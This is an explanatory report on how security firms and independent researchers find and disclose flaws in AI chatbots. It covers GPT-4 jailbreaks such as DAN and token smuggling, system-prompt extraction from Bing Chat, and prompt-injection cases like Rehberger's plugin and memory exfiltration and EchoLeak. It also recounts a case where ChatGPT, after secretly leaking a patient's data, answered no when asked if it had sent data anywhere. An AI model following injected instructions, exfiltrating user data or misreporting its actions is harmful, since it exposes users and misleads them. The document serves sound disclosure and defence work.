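# Security firms and independent researchers as early finders of flaws in AI chatbots

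## Chatbot safeguards, how they fail, and how software flaws are reported

An AI chatbot answers written requests using a large language model, a computer system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The chatbot's developer, the company that builds and operates it, decides what it should not produce, such as working malware or abuse aimed at a real person. Safeguards are the measures meant to keep the chatbot within those limits. Outsiders often find ways past these safeguards within hours or days of a release, as they did with GPT-4 after OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023.

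A finder, a term borrowed from software security, is a person or organisation outside the developer that discovers such a failure, and the failure itself is called a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under that definition, a flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been harmed.

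### What happens to a request

A chatbot's developer puts a system prompt in front of the user's message, with standing instructions that set the chatbot's role, its tone and some of its limits. A bookshop's chatbot, for example, might be instructed to talk about books and deliveries and to leave medical questions to a doctor. The model processes the system prompt and the message as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces its answer one token at a time, selecting each from the likely continuations.

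In safety training, which takes place before release, the developer runs the model on examples of harmful and harmless requests and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it tends to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. This tendency is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and the model contains no separate list of forbidden topics. The training does not guarantee that the model will refuse every harmful request.

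Because training leaves gaps, some developers add a safety classifier. This is a separate, smaller AI system that checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. Anthropic describes the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model as one layer of protection alongside safety training, access controls and offline monitoring.

In cybersecurity, a request to find weak points in code may come from a defender or an attacker. According to Anthropic's account of Fable 5, the company therefore keeps a "safety margin", so the classifier lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Any developer could stop every attack by refusing every request, so the strength of a safeguard means little without its rate of false alarms.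 Because the layers of safeguards vary between products, anyone who claims to have "broken" a chatbot should specify which layers were in place.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and software flaws

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a chatbot to break its developer's rules. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a page of insults about a colleague, but produce the same insults when the user asks for a comic play in which the villain delivers them. Most jailbreaks unblock a single behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Finders and developers both treat it as far more serious, though the industry has no agreed scale for measuring how much more.

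In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party whose text the model reads while working for the user. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The recruiter typed nothing improper and may never learn what happened. The risk is greater when the chatbot can send email or open files, because the attacker can then use those abilities too.

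People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, which the programmer Willison (2024) complained about in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somebody else. Maxime reproduces this test in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Under this definition, the untrusted text can be the user's own typing. The CV case, where a stranger wrote the untrusted text, has a narrower name, indirect prompt injection.

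The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection with queries that keep commands separate from data, and it has largely gone away. David C's article warns that prompt injection may never do so, because a language model has no separate channel for commands and only predicts the next token from a run of tokens. It advises limiting what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

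A chatbot is also an online service with accounts, payment pages and stored conversations, so it can have the same software flaws as any other online service. For example, if an engineer leaves a database of chat logs open to the internet without a password, anyone who finds the address can read them. This flaw doesn't involve the model or require clever prompting, and the engineer can fix it in minutes by closing the database to public access.

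### How software security handles a flaw

Software companies have taken reports from outsiders for some three decades, and AI developers have borrowed most of the resulting customs. The premise, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* puts it, is that vendors have "no monopoly" on discovering the weaknesses in their own products. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and software companies; "vulnerability" is the security profession's word for a flaw that an attacker can use.)

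The finder usually starts by reporting the problem privately to the vendor, often with a proof of concept, a short demonstration that the attack works. The vendor then triages the report, which means reproducing the problem, judging how serious it is and ranking it against everything else in the queue. Engineers write a fix, the vendor ships it, and then the finder, the vendor or both publish the details. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that the process runs differently for online services, where the operator repairs the fault in place and publication is less common. Most chatbots are online services, so a developer can change one overnight, and outsiders may see only that an earlier attack no longer works.

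People who find a software flaw customarily keep the details private for no more than 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, did much to popularize this limit. According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose when details became public, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. With the deadline, the team told vendors in each report that it would publish the details after 90 days, whether or not the flaw had been fixed. By July 2025 it had 2,131 reports under this deadline, and only 95 had become public without a patch, a success rate of 95.5%. These figures show that 90 days is feasible for most software, but they come from Project Zero itself and there is no control group, so the effect of the deadline cannot be separated from the effect of Google's name on the report.

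For several years the team also allowed 30 days after a fix for users to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw that the vendor fixed on day 47 and that became public on day 77. Flaws already under attack had a deadline of seven days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero was dropping the extra 30 days immediately because of AI, and would cut the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days give users little protection. Project Zero's own researchers now find several flaws a week in products where they used to find a few a year. Language models also make it more likely that two people will find the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*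 reports the advice that researchers should press for shorter timelines, since whoever finds a flaw is statistically no longer the only one who knows of it.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public serial number, such as CVE-2016-7613, that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Authorised organisations assign these identifiers under rules that the non-profit MITRE helps to administer. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can reach and use it and how much damage would follow. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and urges security teams to consider not just the score but also whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and what it exposes. Silvanovich goes further and leaves severity out of the decision on when to publish,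 arguing that a low score does not stop attackers from finding the flaw.

Many companies also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope, often through an intermediary such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. AI developers have adopted bug bounties too, but their scopes and legal promises vary considerably.

Security researchers and vendors have long disagreed about when to publish a flaw. Advocates of full disclosure publish everything at once. They argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users deserve the chance to protect themselves, and that public embarrassment gets a fix written faster than a polite private report. Advocates of coordinated disclosure tell the vendor first, because publishing a flaw before there is a patch helps attackers who could not have found it themselves. Vendors used to call this practice "responsible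 disclosure", but finders objected that the irresponsible party was the vendor who failed to act on a report, and CERT/CC avoids the word for that reason. The deadline is a compromise. Project Zero argues that publishing after a missed deadline does little harm, because its reports typically reveal only one of the several flaws needed for an attack, and an attacker able to supply the rest could probably have managed without the report.

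### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary bug

That defence applies poorly to jailbreaks, because the wording of a jailbreak is often the whole attack and a reader needs no further skill to copy it. Other parts of the routine for reporting software flaws also suit jailbreaks poorly.

A programmer can fix a faulty web form by rewriting the lines of code responsible, but a jailbreak has no such lines to patch. A developer can retrain the model, reword the system prompt or extend the classifier. Each of these makes the attack less likely to succeed, but none rules it out. Blocking the offending phrase achieves little because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase it, a point David C makes about prompt injection that also applies to jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues observe that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states, so "fixed" becomes a matter of degree. Even with conventional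 software, people can disagree about whether a bug is fixed. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero has had to argue this with vendors so often that its new policy no longer depends on the answer.

Chance also affects whether a jailbreak works. Because the model picks each token from a range of likely ones, it may refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt the next time. If a jailbreak works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A technique that works one time in ten thus has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. Chance can also mislead developers when they test a fix. If the fix has cut the success rate only to 5%, twenty test runs will all come back clean about 36% of the time, and the engineers may close the report too early. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI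 Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore ask finders to state how often the bad output appears, which a single screenshot cannot show.

Finders must also decide whom to tell, because a jailbreak that works on one developer's model may work on others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) stresses this point in arguing for shared reporting channels. Conventional security has also dealt with flaws that affect several companies. Project Zero, for example, withheld details of the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown for 216 days. The affected makers could examine their own designs for a known weakness, but nobody can tell from a model's weights whether a given jailbreak will carry over, so someone has to try it. The finder must then notify each developer separately, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on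 to competitors. They also note that many jailbreaks end up on social media.

It remains unsettled how far AI flaws call for separate rules. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) treat it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities differ in kind from older ones. They examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reports. The lack of a channel would hinder someone reporting an exposed database as much as someone reporting a jailbreak.

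### Who looks for flaws, and why

Small security firms make their money from tests, advice or protective software, and breaking a famous chatbot's safeguards is inexpensive advertising. They benefit from being early, so they tend to publish within days of a release. The same firm may sell the remedy for the problem it announces, which is a reason to look closely at how it counted its successful attacks.

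University groups want publications, and reviewers expect a repeatable method and results across several models. Academic papers therefore usually offer better measurements but appear months later, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Students and hobbyists don't face these demands. Many are motivated by curiosity, standing among their peers, and occasionally a bounty or a job offer. They are often the fastest of all, but their only record of a flaw may be a dated post and a screenshot.

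A non-profit tester gains influence because its findings reach governments and the press, and a record of useful work helps it win grants. Longpre and Appel rank evaluators by independence, from the developer's own staff, to contractors, to researchers who have no agreement with the developer. A non-profit that tests a model under contract before release sees more than an outsider, but may have less freedom to publish.

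Large technology companies look for flaws in other firms' products partly because they depend on those products and partly for prestige. Some compete with the developer whose system they test. To manage this conflict of interest, Google's Project Zero team normally keeps its unpublished reports from the rest of the company.

Nearly all of these finders benefit more from a successful attack than a failed one. A firm doesn't win customers by reporting that a chatbot withstood its attacks, and a hobbyist whose attack fails has nothing to post. Published attacks therefore show that a safeguard can fail, and sometimes how quickly, but give little idea of how many people tried and failed to break it.

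## Dated posts and press reports: the first days of GPT-4 in March 2023

The people who broke GPT-4's safeguards in March 2023 had been practising on ChatGPT since OpenAI released it in late November 2022, when it ran on an older model, GPT-3.5. They described their successes in forum posts, newsletters and a company blog, and reporters interviewed several of them over the following weeks. Most of these accounts are dated, and a few include the hour, which is enough for a rough timeline.

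### Practice on ChatGPT and Bing

ChatGPT's safeguards lasted less than a day, according to Adversa AI's *Towards Trusted AI Week 49* (2022), a news digest from a company that sells security tests of AI systems. On 6 December, two days before the digest, the firm had published its own review, *ChatGPT Security*. The review's examples rely on role-play, in which the user asks the model to speak as a character. Adversa nested these fictions up to three deep, and ChatGPT flagged neither the questions nor the answers as violations. The firm also got ChatGPT to suggest a wording that got past the content filter of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The evidence is a handful of screenshots, with no record of failed attempts. Adversa used some of the same tricks on GPT-4 three months later.

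The most famous role-play jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", in which the user asks ChatGPT to play a character that has no rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits it to Walker, a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name and posted it on Reddit in December 2022. He told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that it took him about an hour and a half of testing. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* instead credits the first guide, dated 15 December, to another Reddit user, Seabout. A dated post can show at most who published first, and the sources disagree about that for DAN.

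Within days some users found that DAN no longer worked. OpenAI was updating ChatGPT every week, and Walker and others suspected that it was fixing the flaw, though the company declined to comment to The Washington Post. Reddit users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the new versions like software. DAN 5.0, from February 2023, added a points system and a threat that the character would cease to exist if it kept refusing. Even that version did not always work, according to CNBC's *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules*. The creator of DAN 5.0 told Getahun that part of the attraction was seeing how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers.

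Users' jailbreak attempts gave OpenAI free test data. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that each attempt helped the company build its guardrails. OpenAI later confirmed that it had used data from earlier models to make GPT-4 more resistant to jailbreaks. DAN's popularity therefore probably contributed to its failure on GPT-4.

In February 2023, Kevin Liu got Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft was adding to its search engine, to output its system prompt. Liu, a 21-year-old on leave from Stanford University, did this within days of Microsoft's announcement. Adversa AI's *ChatGPT digest* (2023) dates the Ars Technica report of the leak to 10 February. The instructions included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and a rule that the rules were confidential. Marvin von Hagen also extracted the instructions that month, which made it less likely that the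 model had invented the text Liu posted.

Liu's attack was a prompt injection only in the broad sense, since he typed the text himself. Without asking for anything dangerous, he exposed instructions that Microsoft wanted to keep private. Bing Chat turned out to be running on GPT-4, so outsiders had been probing one version of the model for more than a month before OpenAI released it under its own name.

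### From 14 to 18 March

OpenAI released GPT-4 on Tuesday 14 March. *Fortune* published *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) at 5:05 pm Eastern time that day. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could select the new model immediately. OpenAI also published a 98-page technical report, and Willison (2023) blogged about its appendices the same day.

Adversa AI's *GPT-4 Jailbreak and Hacking via RabbitHole attack, Prompt injection, Content moderation bypass* is dated 15 March. The firm's researchers first tried DAN 8.0, the latest version, which worked very well on GPT-3.5 but failed on GPT-4. They then combined tricks from the December review with newer ones, such as asking for harmful and harmless information together, and after a few tries had a jailbreak that got GPT-4 to write a phishing email and hateful text. In separate tests, they extracted the opening words of the model's hidden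 instructions and made it reveal a secret they had told it to keep. The post describes single successes without giving success rates, and it ends with an advertisement for the firm's testing platform.

Adversa has given several figures for how long this took. Its post contains both "within 1 hour" and "within few hours" of the release. A month later, Adversa AI's *Universal LLM Jailbreak* (2023) gave the figure as two hours, and Adversa AI's *Towards Trusted AI Week 16* (2023) gave two hours as the time to publication. According to Wired's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, Alex Polyakov, the firm's chief executive, needed "a couple of hours". The date on the original post doesn't show which figure is right, because it has no hour or time zone. In Eastern time, 15 March ended almost 31 hours after Guzman's article appeared. Adversa has also edited the page since then, and it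 now links to an article by the firm on "agentic AI", a phrase few people used in March 2023, so the one-hour line could be a later addition too.

Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared and rated jailbreaks. By the night of Wednesday 15 March he had tried all of the roughly 70 on the site against GPT-4. In *Report #4* of his newsletter, he counted only seven, written for older models, that still worked well. Most of the others could get swearing and mildly offensive jokes out of the model, but it refused when he asked for something like instructions for building a weapon. Albert had thought OpenAI's claims of improvement were exaggerated but conceded that they were about right.

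Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, had another method working less than two days after the release, according to Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*. He hid the forbidden request inside a programming task. GPT-4 would refuse a direct request for hate speech, but it would help with the code and write the hate speech as the program's supposed output. People who find these flaws call this kind of attack token smuggling. Kumar's prompts also produced violent and discriminatory text and dangerous advice about self-harm.

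Albert generalised Kumar's idea to work for many kinds of request, which he told VentureBeat took about a day. He announced the result on Twitter at 10:04 pm on Thursday 16 March, crediting Kumar and calling it the first jailbreak to get around GPT-4's filters "every time". The post drew more than 1.4 million views. On 18 March he added two more jailbreaks, both of which nested one fiction inside another, much as Adversa had done with ChatGPT in December.

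The timing of Kumar's discovery is less clear than Vice's account suggests. Albert (2023), in *Report #5*, wrote that Kumar had tried to contact OpenAI about the method weeks before the public post. Albert posted only two days after GPT-4's release, so Kumar must have had at least the idea while working with an earlier model. He therefore took two days to get a known technique working on GPT-4, and someone inventing it might have needed far longer.

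When several people asked Albert why he had not reported the jailbreak to OpenAI first, he answered that the company already knew about many of these weaknesses and that publishing them would encourage others to find more. He made an exception for flaws that expose users' data, which he thought people should always report confidentially. His argument conflicts with the custom of coordinated disclosure, but it has some support from Kumar's private approach, which had produced no visible result.

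Albert sold no security services, but he also had something to gain from publishing early. His newsletter gained 414 subscribers in the week before *Report #4* and 1,304 in the week after it, a considerable reward for a student with a new publication.

### Partial fixes and a "universal" jailbreak

About a week after receiving Kumar's prompts, reporters at Vice ran them again and got weaker results. A prompt that had produced dangerous advice about pills now produced advice on overcoming addiction to them. Another answer began by attacking atheists but ended by calling for tolerance. Vice concluded that OpenAI appeared to have patched the jailbreaks, and Kumar agreed that hate speech against minorities had become harder to get.

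OpenAI did not comment, so the explanation remains an inference. A single rerun of each prompt cannot show whether the result was due to a patch or to chance. Kumar's experience makes a change in the model more likely, though he didn't publish any counts either. Albert told VentureBeat that jailbreaks usually kept working for some time and that most stopped only when OpenAI trained the model further or replaced it.

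New jailbreaks kept appearing. In April, Albert announced in *Report 8* what he called the simplest one he had ever made. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described another, which a visitor to Albert's site had sent him. It was disguised as a translation task and could get GPT-4 to give instructions for an incendiary weapon. An older role-play prompt that had worked on GPT-3.5 succeeded only occasionally on GPT-4. Metz found that the jailbreakers included university professors as well as students and anonymous Reddit users. One professor, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, hid a false statement about himself in white text on his own web page, and a day or two later Bing's chatbot repeated it.

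On 13 April Adversa AI published a jailbreak that it called "universal", mainly meaning that it worked on different companies' models. The method combined a fictional dialogue with an old way of getting sensitive words past content filters, and the firm reported that it worked on GPT-4, Bing Chat, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. "Universal" usually means that a jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests. The firm said that its method did this too, but demonstrated it on only two topics, stealing a car and making drugs.

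The tests include one useful comparison. Bing Chat explained how to start a car without a key even when the researchers asked plainly, so that answer couldn't show that the jailbreak worked. They switched to the drug question, which Bing refused when they asked it directly but answered when they used the jailbreak. The firm, which profits from successful attacks, also made the rare admission that many techniques that easily worked on ChatGPT had failed on Claude, and it praised Anthropic for this.

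Adversa said it had tried to make the demonstration as safe as possible and to avoid releasing an easy-to-use weapon, but its post included the wording of its prompts. The post also offered the firm's help to companies that wanted to use AI securely.

### OpenAI's own red team

GPT-4 went through months of hostile testing before its release in March 2023. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. More than 50 people took part, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks. Their fields included chemistry, cybersecurity, law, education and nuclear risks. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its selection favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

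Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of the red team's members for the *Financial Times*. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most had received about $100 an hour. If those hours were typical of 50 testers, the whole exercise took between 500 and 2,000 hours. Albert argued in his newsletter that 1,000 people writing jailbreaks would discover many more methods than ten researchers in a laboratory. At two hours each, that many people could match the red team's upper total in one evening, although they would lack the experts' knowledge of chemistry or weapons.

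The red team members' expertise affected what they found. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI, was surprised by the detail in the model's advice on attacking military systems. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions, and more invented facts in Farsi than in English. An ordinary user could run into many of these flaws without attempting a jailbreak.

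Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that GPT-4's answers became considerably safer during the project. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, tried hard to get the model to recommend conversion therapy, but it resisted even when he adopted a religious persona. The experts had used early versions and versions with unfinished safeguards, so their work is weaker evidence of how long the released version would withstand such attempts.

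OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The model could still be jailbroken quickly, because that figure describes the average response to a fixed set of prompts, whereas a jailbreaker keeps changing the prompt and needs only one version to work.

OpenAI stated in the technical report that jailbreaks still existed, and in the system card that its safeguards were "limited and remain brittle in some cases". The card gives two examples of jailbreaks on the launch version of GPT-4. One uses a hostile system prompt, which OpenAI described as among the most effective attacks at the time. Ordinary ChatGPT users could not write system prompts, but programmers building on the model could. The other is a role-play jailbreak similar to DAN. Many old role-play prompts had stopped working, but this example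 suggests that Albert overstated the change when he told Vice that GPT-4 no longer allowed role-play jailbreaks.

Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who had been on the red team, supported red-teaming, but Vice quoted him as "increasingly concerned that it is far from sufficient". Kumar wanted OpenAI to use a larger and more varied red team or to pay outsiders for reports. On 16 March, a few hours before Albert announced the jailbreak, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme. OpenAI opened one in April that excluded jailbreaks.

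Heather Frase, who had tested whether GPT-4 could assist with crimes, told Murgia that systems behave differently once people are using them, and proposed a public register of incidents. A later revision of the system card contains an example of what wider use can reveal. In it, OpenAI thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer, for being the first to publicly identify that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in plain English.

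### Was GPT-4 "broken within hours"?

Time to first jailbreak is the interval between a model's public release and the first time someone bypasses its safeguards. The accounts from March 2023 give very different values, partly because the writers counted different events as the first bypass.

| Account | Time given | Event that stops the clock | What counted as a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before release | The company's own testing | Two example attacks on the launch version |
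| Adversa AI | One hour, two hours or "few hours" | Success in some versions, publication in another | A phishing email, hateful text and similar output |
| Albert, testing old jailbreaks | By the night of 15 March | Completion of his tests | Seven of about 70 that he judged to work well |
| Kumar, as told to Vice | Less than two days | A working method | Hateful, violent and dangerous text |
| Albert, adapting Kumar's method | 10:04 pm on 16 March | Publication | A jailbreak that worked "every time" |

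The starting point for measuring how quickly people found flaws is also uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March, but Bing's users had been talking to a version of it since February, and OpenAI's red team had started testing it the previous August. The seven jailbreaks that still worked in Albert's test were also older than the release. Adversa's researchers may have needed only a few tries on the day, but they already had methods they had been developing since at least December.

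The answer depends even more on the definition of success. Most of the 70 jailbreaks on Albert's site broke GPT-4 if a swear word or a mildly offensive joke counts, but far fewer did if the model must give detailed help with something dangerous. Under a stricter test, the dangerous help would also have to be correct and not something the reader could have found with a search engine. None of the early posts examined either condition, though Adversa conceded that people could find answers to questions like its car example online. Albert's "every time" is the most demanding standard in the table, but he didn't say how many trials he ran.

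How quickly someone finds a jailbreak also depends on how many people are trying. Suppose one person would need 100 hours on average to find one, with the same chance of success at every moment. If 1,000 such people start at the release and work independently, the first succeeds after six minutes on average. Real jailbreakers copy each other and vary in skill, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they show how a model ten times harder to break than its predecessor could be broken just as quickly if ten times as many people attacked it.

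This helps to explain why GPT-4 was broken within about two days even though Albert and Kumar both found it harder to break than GPT-3.5. Their judgement deserves some weight, since both had spent time attacking the earlier model. Albert's count of seven in 70 is weaker evidence than it looks. People had put those prompts on his site because they worked on older models, so many would probably have failed on any new model, even one with equally weak safeguards. A fairer comparison would give the same people the same time to invent attacks on each model.

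A dated post gives only an upper limit on the time to first jailbreak. If a working attack was online on 16 March, somebody had succeeded by then, but somebody else, such as a criminal with good reason to keep quiet, may have succeeded earlier. The limit is also only as reliable as the post's date and demonstration, and Adversa's fastest figure is on a page that the firm controls and has since changed.

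Adversa could well have succeeded within an hour or two, because some old jailbreaks still worked, its staff had experience, and OpenAI itself had shown that similar attacks could succeed. But Adversa sells this kind of testing and has given more than one figure for how long it took. Albert's results are better evidence of the timing, because he had no testing service to sell and reported that about nine in ten of his jailbreaks did not work well. They date the first success to no later than the night of 15 March, about a day and a half after the release.

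## Case reports: flaws that security companies found in chatbots on the market

In March 2023, jailbreakers mostly got GPT-4 to write forbidden text on their own screens. By May, ChatGPT could open web pages and read email for its users, so a flaw could expose one person's data to another. Security companies and independent researchers have since published many case reports on such flaws. Each describes one weakness, the data at risk and usually the fix. Some of these firms also publish jailbreak reports when a new model comes out, which are much harder for outsiders to check.

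### Rehberger on ChatGPT's plugins and memory

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, began with ChatGPT's plugins, which connected it to outside services. While ChatGPT was reading a web page for him, text on the page made it search for flights through Expedia's plugin, though he had not asked it to. He then looked for a more powerful plugin and chose Zapier's, which could read a user's email once the user had given permission.

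Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes an attack in which the victim asks ChatGPT to read a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. The instructions make ChatGPT summarise the victim's latest email, add the summary to a web address on the attacker's server and open that address, which sends the summary to the attacker. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Zapier promptly added a confirmation step that only the logged-in user could complete.

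Willison (2023) wrote on 19 May that Rehberger's attack was the first working one he had seen that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger had not yet shared the wording of the attack, but he published it in a later post that also reported Zapier's fix.

OpenAI took much longer to address another of Rehberger's reports. On 9 April 2023 he told the company that a prompt injection could make ChatGPT display an image from an attacker's server and put the user's data in the image's address. According to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, OpenAI marked the report "won't fix". In December it added a check on such addresses, but only to the ChatGPT website. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and in 2024 the Mac and Android apps had the same weakness.

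That year OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, a set of notes that carries over from one conversation to the next. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue, a distinction that also affects what companies pay bounties for. In June he sent a demonstration that combined the two weaknesses. One visit to a malicious page planted a memory that made ChatGPT send the attacker everything the user typed from then on, including in new conversations.

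OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, 17 months after the first report that images could be used to steal data. The fix blocked that method but left the underlying prompt injection in place, and Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* warned that websites could still plant memories.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones at a lower cost. Researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz examined DeepSeek's defences from the outside. They listed about 30 of the company's internet addresses, most of which looked harmless, and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password.

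The database held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. A visitor could also run commands on it. Wiz suggested that an attacker might also have been able to take passwords and files from the server, depending on settings that its researchers did not test. They stopped after listing what the database contained, to avoid intruding further.

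Wiz reported the problem immediately and DeepSeek promptly closed the database, though Wiz gave no date for either step. According to Fortune (2025), Wiz published its account on Wednesday, 29 January. The start date of the logs shows how far back the data went, but not how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had copied it.

This was an ordinary configuration mistake, and Wiz concluded from it that the immediate risks of AI services come from the infrastructure around them. Wiz sells cloud security, so the conclusion suits its business, but several later cases support it.

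### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it retrieves emails and files that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone can email that employee, so a stranger's text can end up beside confidential documents in the prompt.

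Aim Labs, the research arm of the start-up Aim Security, built an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that it named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it works. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions that seem to address its human reader, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections lets it through. When the employee later asks Copilot something, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information it can access into the address of an image. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. Microsoft had restricted the sites from which images could load, but a permitted Microsoft service would forward the request to the attacker.

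The data at risk included emails, files, Teams messages and the conversation with Copilot. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record of the flaw from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, said his team had spent about three months studying how Copilot works. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May, and Aim withheld its research until 11 June, when the fix was complete. Gruss thought five months was a very long time for this. He said the flaw was new to Microsoft and that finding and educating the right teams took time. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

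EchoLeak, which Aim described as the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, still requires some action by the victim. The victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link, but does have to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email. Aim made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many workplace topics. The firm reported that this worked for various questions, but didn't say how often.

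The word "first" is also open to dispute. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's claim is narrower than the headline. He acknowledges earlier thefts of data but argues that they either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or could take only limited data. Rehberger's plugin attack fits that description, because the victim had to ask for the malicious page.

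*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study of the flaw by two researchers at George Washington University. They go further than Aim and call earlier attacks largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches in the real world, though this flaw had no known victims either. Their timeline and account of the attack rely on Aim's report, so the paper adds advice on defences but doesn't independently confirm the finding. Microsoft's fix and public advisory are better confirmation.

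### Cases from 2026

Check Point, an Israeli security company, found a leak in the part of ChatGPT that runs programs to analyse users' files. OpenAI had cut this part off from the internet, but programs running there could still look up website names. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the company's researchers hid data in those lookups and collected it on their own server. The victim only had to paste in a prompt that promised better results, or open a customised version of ChatGPT that an attacker had built.

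The researchers demonstrated the leak with a customised "personal doctor". A user uploaded laboratory results and asked for an interpretation, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. When asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, ChatGPT answered no. OpenAI finished its fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March. OpenAI told the firm that it had already found the underlying problem itself.

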